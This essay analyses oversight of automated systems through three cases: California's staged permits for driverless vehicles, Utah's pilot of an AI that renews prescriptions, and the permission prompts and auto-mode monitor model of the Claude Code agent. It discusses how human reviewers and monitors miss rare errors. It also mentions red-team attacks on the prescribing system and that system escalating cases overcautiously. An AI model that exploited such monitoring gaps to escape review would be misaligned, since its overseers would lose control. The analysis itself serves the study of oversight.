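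None of the three articles sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could answer much of Green's objection by asking organisations to plant errors, report the share that reviewers catch, and repeat the test whenever the machine improves. If reviewers catch few of them, the organisation would have to show that the system is safe enough without human review, or stop using it.

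## California's permit stages for self-driving vehicles

Uber needed no permit in Arizona, so no authority had to decide whether its cars were ready for public roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes that decision in stages, under new rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The rules also allow self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which the state had barred. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that the DMV had been working on rules for such vehicles since 2023, when the governor vetoed a bill to keep driverless trucks off the roads.

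### Three stages

California authorises self-driving vehicles in three stages, in order: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Before the first stage, the company must test its vehicles off public roads in conditions as close as practicable to those they will meet.

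| Stage | Test driver in the car | Miles needed first, light vehicles | Miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | No | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Driverless deployment | No | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |

Vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Companies may carry members of the public during testing but can't charge them.

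The miles must cover the whole operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, hours and weather the company designed the system for. For light vehicles, only miles driven under a California permit count. A maker of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles with a driver, but California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets it do up to 400,000 of them in other states if it supplies the same reports as for testing in California. The deployment rules allow the same share for the driverless miles. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, therefore puts the minimum for a driverless truck at 1,000,000 miles, 200,000 of them in California.

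Conditions outside California must be the same or comparable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that comparable roads share features such as road type, speed, climate, signs and markings. The allowance helps companies already testing in Texas and Arizona, to which California had lost considerable ground, according to Cannon's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (2026).

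Heavy vehicles must cover ten times as many miles, but the difference in driving time can be less than fourfold. A truck averaging 55 mph takes about 9,100 hours to cover its required 500,000 miles, while a city car averaging 20 mph takes 2,500 hours to cover its 50,000.

### Who may be a test driver

A test driver must watch the road and the car and be able to take over immediately. The California DMV requires companies to teach drivers what the system can and can't do, including instruction behind the wheel from an experienced driver. Drivers also learn defensive driving and practise recovering from dangerous situations. The training must suit their experience and the maturity of the technology, but the rules set no minimum number of hours, so companies largely decide how much training to give.

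Drivers must have held a valid licence for three years and have no more than one violation point. They must not have caused a crash that injured or killed someone, and must not have been convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years.

These conditions are a reasonable way to exclude bad drivers but do little to keep good drivers attentive. After the Tempe crash, Uber added a second person, a camera to track the driver's gaze, and a limit on hours at the wheel. California requires none of these for light vehicles, although test drivers of heavy vehicles must obey the usual limits on truckers' hours. A company could include such measures in its safety case.

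### What 50,000 miles can show

If a company drives 50,000 miles without a given kind of event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the event happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. For the 500,000 miles required for trucks, the figure is once in 167,000. The regulation requires the company to drive the miles, report what went wrong and submit an assessment for the DMV to judge, but the miles don't have to be free of crashes or failures.

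American roads see about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in 80 million. To show that a system is no worse, a company would need three times that distance without a death:

3 × 80 million = 240 million miles

Vehicles with testing permits in California drove a total of just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV. At that rate they would need about 27 years, assuming the software stays the same throughout.

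The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence because a test driver is in the car. If the driver prevents 90% of the crashes the system would otherwise cause, a crash-free record shows only that the system alone would crash less than once in about 1,700 miles. The driverless stage gives the first direct evidence of how the car performs without a person on board to correct it.

The mileage requirement helps find frequent problems. The next table gives the chance that an event happens at least once during the required miles.

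| How often the event happens | Chance in 50,000 miles | Chance in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 miles | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 50,000 miles | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 500,000 miles | 10% | 63% |
| Once in 80 million miles | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Driving 50,000 test miles will almost certainly reveal whether a car regularly misreads a local type of junction, though it probably won't reveal a fault that kills someone every few million miles. The miles also test the company's maintenance and staff. But the requirement is no great obstacle to a large company, since California's test vehicles together drive 50,000 miles in about two days.

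### What the safety case must add

Test miles can't establish how often the system will kill someone, so the safety case has to address rare and severe crashes. It must show that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk, but the rules don't set a numerical threshold for "unreasonable".

The safety case must cover component faults, dangers that arise when everything works as designed, AI-specific risks, cybersecurity and daily operations. The second category matters because no sensor had failed in the Tempe crash, and the software followed its design when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

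A safety case can reach much smaller risks than a mileage count because engineers can create a rare situation on purpose. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles. A company is unlikely to meet this in 50,000 miles, but it can stage it 1,000 times with a dummy or in simulation. If the car avoids the child every time, the rule of three puts its failure rate in that situation below 0.3%:

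1 in 1,000,000 × 0.003 = 1 in about 330 million miles

The result is reliable only if the staged version is realistic and the estimate of how often children run out is accurate. The company also has to repeat this for every other kind of dangerous situation, including those nobody has thought of. The rules suggest that a company describe how its testing covers "unknown unsafe scenarios", which is probably the hardest part to do convincingly. Driving on real roads helps because the company can add each unexpected situation it meets to the list.

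The California DMV receives a description of the safety case and its evidence, but not all the evidence, which it says may be highly technical and voluminous. It may consult outside experts. The DMV says no single overarching safety standard exists for these systems, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. This makes sense for a young technology, but a weak argument may be hard to recognise without the underlying data.

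Software updates are a gap in the scheme. The DMV proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the idea after commenters called it unclear and burdensome. Companies now submit one with an application, or when the DMV asks. An update alone doesn't require new test miles, so a company can replace much of the software it used to qualify for its permit. Restarting the mileage count after every update would be worse, since it would discourage companies from fixing faults. A better compromise might be to require a new safety case only for updates that change how the car detects people or decides to brake.

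### Why disengagements are a poor measure

From 2014, California required companies to report disengagements, the moments when the test driver takes over or the system switches off. The public figures made it tempting to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

Suppose two companies each drive 50,000 miles. Cautious drivers at the first take over 50 times, and five of those takeovers prevent a crash. Drivers at the second take over ten times, and eight of those takeovers prevent a crash. Measured by miles per takeover, the second company looks five times as good, although its system is more dangerous. It could improve its figure further by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would leave them less time to prevent a crash.

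The new rules drop disengagement reports, which the DMV says gave no meaningful insight into safety. Instead, companies must file monthly reports of each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They must include an incident even if a later simulation predicted no crash. The industry had opposed wider reporting of disengagements and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety.

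The new measure removes routine takeovers from the count, but it gives the company more discretion. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the software detected but misjudged, the company must decide whether that was a malfunction. A better record would list every takeover and the reason for it, with a random sample checked independently. Disengagements are a bad way to rank companies, but examining them one by one can still provide useful evidence.

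Companies must also report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres a second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car measures these figures itself, so they don't depend on anyone's view of what counts as a failure. But they don't show whether the car was right to brake hard, as it would be for a child. Reports therefore include what the system identified as the reason for braking, with an option for "no recognized object".

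### Moving up and being sent back

Some changes send part of a company's operation back to an earlier stage. If a company that tests without drivers wants to add a new area, type of road or time of day, it must first drive 25,000 miles under those conditions with a test driver, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. The same applies if it raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, introduces a new model, changes the level of automation or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in rain. Once a company has a deployment permit, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets it drive the extra miles with or without a test driver.

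The DMV can also impose restrictions after an incident. It can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours, limit speed or driving in bad weather, or order a test driver back into the car. For more serious problems it can suspend or revoke a permit, usually after 15 days' notice for testing and 30 for deployment, but immediately if there is an imminent hazard. To get a suspension lifted, a company must describe how it has addressed the problem. The rules don't require it to drive the original miles again, which seems lenient if the problem was in the driving software.

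Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, went through the stages slowly. California permitted it to test with drivers in 2014 and without them in 2018. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission, which separately authorises passenger services, let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area, including much of the Bay Area and southern California.

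Cruise, owned by General Motors, received the same permission for paid rides in August 2023 but lost its driverless permits within three months. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it only video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video but connection problems had probably prevented it, and that staff hadn't pointed out the dragging.

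Cruise kept its permit to test with drivers, so the DMV had moved it back to the first stage. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Companies supply nearly all the evidence in California's scheme, so concealment is arguably a stronger reason to suspend a permit than a single crash. The current rules still allow the DMV to suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

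Tesla could move faster in Texas, which then required no comparable sequence of permits. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, when its California permit only allowed it to test with a driver. In Austin, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The monitor could request a stop but had no steering wheel or pedals, and so had fewer ways to intervene than a test driver in California. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor. Introducing the change in part of the fleet is a sensible precaution, but Tesla itself decided when it had enough evidence to do so.

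In April 2026 China reportedly stopped issuing new permits for self-driving vehicles. It is unclear whether the halt is still in force. Unlike the suspension of Cruise, a general halt holds back companies regardless of their safety records. Such a halt can be justified if regulators suspect a weakness that many systems share.

### When the observer is somewhere else

California divides the people who support driverless cars remotely into two groups. A remote driver can steer and brake the car in real time. A remote assistant gives it information or a new goal, such as a way around a blocked lane, while the car continues to drive itself. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop.

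Remote drivers need a state permit and much the same driving record as test drivers, and their employer must assess the risk of fatigue. Remote assistants need a driving licence and the company's training and certification for each type of request, but no state permit. The California DMV had proposed a permit for assistants but dropped it after accepting the objection that they don't drive. It also considered individual permits a burden because these workers may change jobs often.

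Distance alone doesn't make an observer useless. In Tempe, an attentive operator in the seat would have needed 2.6 of the 3.9 seconds available. For a remote driver watching that car continuously, suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the command takes another quarter to return:

2.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.1 seconds needed, against 3.9 available

This remote driver could still have stopped the car if the connection held and the picture was clear enough to show a person in the dark. A remote assistant probably couldn't have, because assistants usually look at a car only after it signals for help, and the Uber car didn't detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Remote assistance can therefore prevent a crash that develops slowly, such as when a car stops on a railway line, but it is little use against a danger the car hasn't detected.

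The economic case for remote assistance depends on each person supporting many cars. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. California doesn't limit the number of cars per assistant, but a company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have available, and must state the average and maximum connection delay in its safety case.

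One remote assistant per 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day. If each car asks for help every two hours and each request takes two minutes, 3,000 cars make 1,500 requests an hour, and 70 assistants can handle 2,100. But a single event can make many cars ask for help at once. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 800 of the cars start asking every ten minutes, those cars alone make 4,800 requests an hour. In December 2025, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped at dark traffic lights during a power cut, and the company said that a surge in requests had delayed its responses.

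When a driverless car can't tell what to do, stopping is usually safer than driving on, but a stopped car can block a fire engine. Companies must therefore report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs someone to drive or retrieve it. For light vehicles, the new rules also require staff to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct the fleet away from an emergency area within two minutes of a request. A car at 25 mph travels about 335 metres in 30 seconds, so these limits are meant for managing incidents, not preventing crashes.

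Remote staff can prevent further harm after a collision if the car waits for them. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. At 7 mph, a car covers that distance in about two seconds, too little time for a remote assistant to open the video and understand it. The assistant would have time if the car stayed still after any possible collision with a person until someone had checked around and beneath it. Staying still on a fast road is also risky, so the company would have to decide in advance where the car should wait and where it should first move out of traffic.

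## An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

A request to renew a prescription can usually wait a few hours, so a doctor has time to check a machine's answer before anyone acts on it. Utah has used such checks to test an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers free health advice from a chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state's Department of Commerce called the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals. Under the plan, doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later.

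### What the agreement allows

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and an industry's regulator can together suspend a state rule temporarily so that a company can test an AI product the rule would otherwise block. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool to help diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

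The Utah Office of AI Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025. Its text, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. It may renew only about 190 listed drugs, many of them for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*.

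Patients first prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The software compares the details with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. Patients then answer questions about whether the drug is working, its side effects, their other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, the software sends the renewal to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. At launch the company charged $4 a renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

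Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The state can therefore withdraw permission more easily than California's DMV can, since the DMV normally has to give notice first.

### Three phases

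Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal, which the agreement incorporates as Schedule B, sets out the phases:

| Phase | Covers | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

The signed text sets phase one at 250 patients altogether and has doctors check every decision in phase two. Press reports differ on both points. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says doctors would check only 10% of cases in phase two. The state has changed the rule for leaving phase one since the text was signed. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's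 *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves on separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office mentions no change to the checks in phase two.

Counting by group is an improvement, because 250 good decisions about cholesterol drugs are little evidence that the system handles blood thinners well. Hospitals likewise let a trainee remove an appendix unsupervised but not operate on the bowel. If the groups are the drug list's classes, of which there are at least nine, doctors must check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance for every group to reach the next stage. However, the class for blood thinners contains aspirin as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which carry a higher risk of bleeding. If most of its 250 renewals were for aspirin, the group could advance with little evidence about the other two.

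The agreement lists several measures for each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI and what share of requests the AI approves, but it sets no pass marks. The office therefore has to decide case by case what is good enough. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety, since a system that approved every request would have the highest rate.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when doctors were still checking every renewal in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%. A second doctor then looked at those. Fierce Healthcare reports that either the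 first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| **AI passes the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agrees that this was necessary | 193 |
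| Doctor considers it overcautious | 87 |

Neither report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 95% confidence interval around the 91% runs from about 84% to 95% if doctors reviewed 100 recommended renewals, and from about 89% to 93% if they reviewed 1,000.

The 97% also flatters the system. A second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, and so could only raise the figure. Suppose the second doctor had looked at every case and had also questioned 9% of them. Both doctors questioned 3%, so each would have questioned another 6% that the other accepted. The share that both accepted would then be

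100 − 3 − 6 − 6 = 85%

Officials told the state's medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides. This is plausible, since the two doctors in the example agree with each other in 88% of cases. Some disagreement therefore seems normal in these decisions, but the AI's mistakes could still be more dangerous than a doctor's.

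The office welcomed the overcaution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the system approved all 87 cases that doctors thought it had escalated needlessly, it would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%. Doctors' agreement with its earlier recommendations would be weak evidence about the additional approvals, because the AI had previously escalated those cases as doubtful.

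After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it analysed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Because doctors approved every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctors together, not the AI alone.

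### Why agreement is not accuracy

Unless a doctor could have detected a mistake in a renewal, the doctor's agreement doesn't show that the renewal was right. In Utah, Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case using the information its AI had gathered. The company needed good results to move to a phase with fewer checks. Nothing suggests that the doctors approved renewals they doubted, but they had a conflict of interest similar to that of surgical proctors paid by manufacturers.

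The greater weakness is probably that the doctor and the AI share the same information. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of AI Policy itself lists facts that may be missing from a record of filled prescriptions but present in a full health record, such as declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital letter stopping the drug. If the patient doesn't mention the hospital letter, the AI recommends renewal, the doctor sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as agreement. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation before judging a case may also accept errors they would otherwise have caught, as doctors did in the trials with faulty AI advice.

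A system can be dangerous even if its decisions almost always match a perfect doctor's. Suppose 995 of 1,000 prescriptions are safe to renew and renewing the other five would seriously harm the patients. A program that approved every request would agree with the doctor 99.5% of the time and miss all five dangerous cases.

The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, in a study its founders co-wrote. The AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, but its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Perhaps many minor illnesses have much the same treatment, so a wrong diagnosis often doesn't change it. In a renewal for a chronic condition, an unnoticed change in the patient's health could matter much more.

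A better test would use doctors who don't work for the company, can see the patient's full record and decide before they learn the AI's answer. The state could also send in test patients with a hidden problem, such as a second drug that interacts with the first, and count how often the AI catches it. Utah has begun an independent evaluation of the pilot. Its value will depend on whether the evaluators have information that Doctronic's doctors lacked.

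### What clean reviews and samples can show

Suppose doctors had found nothing wrong with the first 250 renewals. By the rule of three, the true error rate would be below about 1.2%. If the next 1,000 were also clean, the limit would fall to

3 / 1,250 = 0.24%

or about one in 417. An error that affects one renewal in 1,000 would still have a 29% chance (0.999¹²⁵⁰) of not appearing at all.

These limits assume that the renewals are independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. If nobody has told the AI about a patient's kidney disease, three renewals for that patient are not three independent tests. The original rule counted patients, which was better in this respect than counting prescriptions, as the new rule does.

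In phase three, doctors would check only 5–10% of renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 renewals contain ten errors. The chance that a 10% sample includes none of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The chance is 60% with a 5% sample, or with a 10% sample if doctors recognise only half of the errors they see. Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If one renewal in 100 were wrong, a 10% sample of 10,000 renewals would almost certainly include several errors.

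With monthly checks, a doctor may also find an error only after the patient has taken most of a 30-day supply, which is a serious problem if the drug is a blood thinner. The state could have doctors keep checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs in advance and sample only the rest. If the riskiest drugs made up 5% of renewals and doctors sampled 10% of the others, they would check 500 of every 10,000 renewals in advance and 950 afterwards.

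### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In a letter on 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion. It argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because someone has to consider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without such an assessment, patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar argument in May.

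The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still checking every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals. They also said the board's role was advisory, and complained that sending the letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the open-meetings law. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later said members had been told that nobody was going to ask them, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report.

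The state's reply was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it didn't settle the board's main objection. In phase three, most patients would get their renewal without any doctor reassessing them.

The board compared the AI with a careful review that many patients don't get. In its memorandum of 6 May, the office observed that doctors often work through a queue of renewal requests with little attention to each patient's recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's permission. The office also cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. For someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets, an imperfect renewal may be safer than none. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in chronic illness, the kind of illness the pilot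 covers.

After the letter, the state and the board set up a joint working group. The state also arranged for a third party to check Doctronic's figures. It removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets. For certain blood thinners, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year after that.

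The office considered making access to health records, or a free video visit, a condition of renewal. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and record why any patients declined. One reason it gave was that a doctor was already checking every renewal. That reason is weak because those checks end with phase one, and the doctor may not have the patient's record either. The office also argued that the list excluded the drugs for which a record would matter most. But in the same memorandum it asked for blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, so the exclusion was evidently incomplete.

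### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello of Stanford University raised two further concerns in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted product without the scrutiny the original received. The state has since listed her as a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI.

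Doctronic's terms of service made the liability problem worse by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet according to Becker's Hospital Review, the company had malpractice insurance that held the AI to the same standard as a doctor. In its memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's slides list updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

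The doctor named on the prescription still has an odd role. The office calls this doctor the accountable practitioner behind every order and says the licensing standards for such professionals are unchanged. But under the agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI handled, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who in phase three may never see the renewal and so couldn't stop it. Patients can still sue, but a doctor's name on the prescription gives them less assurance than they might assume.

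The agreement limits scope creep fairly well. The AI may renew only the listed drugs, and any change to the proposal needs the office's written approval. But Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe, and the list could keep growing one drug at a time. The three phases also don't require the software to return to prior review after an update, such as one that makes it less cautious.

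### Where the pilot stood and what newer ones require

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in March 2026, predicted in its abstract that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of the first large-scale uses of an autonomous AI agent in medicine. According to The Insider, doctors were still checking every decision in July, though Doctronic expected this to end soon. The pilot's original term ended in October. In late November, the Utah Office of AI Policy's published answers mentioned neither an extension nor a move to phase two, so it is unclear whether the pilot continued. Doctronic claimed on its website that it had the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which was true of the later phases but not of phase one.

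Utah has approved other pilots with clearer criteria. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April that Legion Health's AI may renew prescriptions for a narrow set of psychiatric drugs. It must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects, for example, suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions are renewed and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They check the next 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99%. After that, random samples are checked monthly.

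Nolla Health's AI goes further by issuing initial prescriptions, though only for creams and other topical acne treatments. The pilot began in September 2026. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. After that, doctors review a weekly sample.

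The office describes stricter rules for pilots of this kind. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that must prevent the AI from prescribing. In the final stage, doctors must check at least 10% of cases each month. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to checking every prescription beforehand. This automatic return to an earlier stage improves on the Doctronic agreement.

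The 95% and 98% pass marks mean little unless the state defines agreement precisely. Doctronic's agreement rate of 91%, based on the first doctor's view, would fail both. Its rate of 97%, based on either doctor's view, would pass only the 95% mark.

The rule about hard stops is better because it concerns the errors most likely to cause harm, but it is also hard to test. If only 20 of 400 patients have a condition that should stop the AI, and it stops for all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the full formula behind the rule of three. Test patients with such conditions could provide many more cases. The Utah Office of AI Policy now also tests and deliberately attacks a product before signing an agreement, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

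Utah can't waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In January the FDA said the Doctronic programme was outside its purview. By July it had said it had authorised no AI chatbot but intended to take a restrained approach.

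### A "digital residency"

In their slides for the medical board, state officials asked for help with about 40 new proposals and set out four possible models for long-term regulation. In one, which resembles a doctor's career, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules as it does for doctors. Under the other three, an AI would work under a doctor's supervision, be proven in clinical trials, or be monitored for as long as it was in use.

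Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, also favours licensing. In *Health Affairs* he argued that medicine needs common standards for when an AI is ready to practise, like those it developed to protect patients from poorly trained doctors. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states are preparing bills to license medical AI, according to The Insider. Many are using a template from the Cicero Institute, a non-profit founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir.

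With a licence, patients would have somewhere to complain, and a regulator could revoke the licence. But an AI, unlike a newly qualified doctor, can change overnight with an update, and any new fault can affect every patient who uses it. A licence would therefore have to apply to a particular version. Testing each version is easier than re-examining a doctor, because an examiner can put the same 1,000 difficult cases to the software after every update. The examiner would have to keep those cases secret, or companies could adjust their software to pass.

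## AI software agents that ask for permission

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or spend money. It acts far more often and in more ways than Doctronic's system in Utah, which makes one kind of decision and, in the first phase, has a doctor check every one. In early 2026 agents were common in software development but rare elsewhere, according to an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder, a technology news site. Much of the public evidence about how people supervise agents concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and comes from Anthropic.

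### Permission settings as stages

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked the user by default before every file change and every command. This is prior review by the user. Users can widen the agent's permission by listing commands it may run without asking, such as one that formats code. They can also confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it needs fewer approvals because it can do less damage. The widest setting, whose name begins with "dangerously", turns off all prompts.

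These settings resemble stages, but a user doesn't need evidence to move to a more permissive one. A company in California must drive 50,000 miles before it may remove the test driver, while a Claude Code user only has to change a setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

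Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to a summary of the same study on the personal site jc-aiwiki. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

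That may be a sensible change, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in soon enough. How long they have to watch also matters. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the very longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In Mackworth's clock experiment, people were already worse at noticing signals after half an hour.

### How carefully users read the prompts

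Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they were willing to say no. However, people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and there is less to disagree with in a single command.

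Anthropic tested attention more directly by changing the text of one permission prompt, at some point in each session, to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

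The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. People who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who met the dangerous command earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that asks less often gets more work done. But the fall in the catch rate is consistent with the older experiments on rare errors, and even tripling the 13.6% catch rate would leave most dangerous commands undetected.

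### An automatic check in place of the user

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, delegates most approvals to a second AI model. The agent can read files and make edits inside the user's project, which are easy to undo, without a check. The second model checks every other action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Because both are Claude models, the second may miss some of the same problems as the agent.

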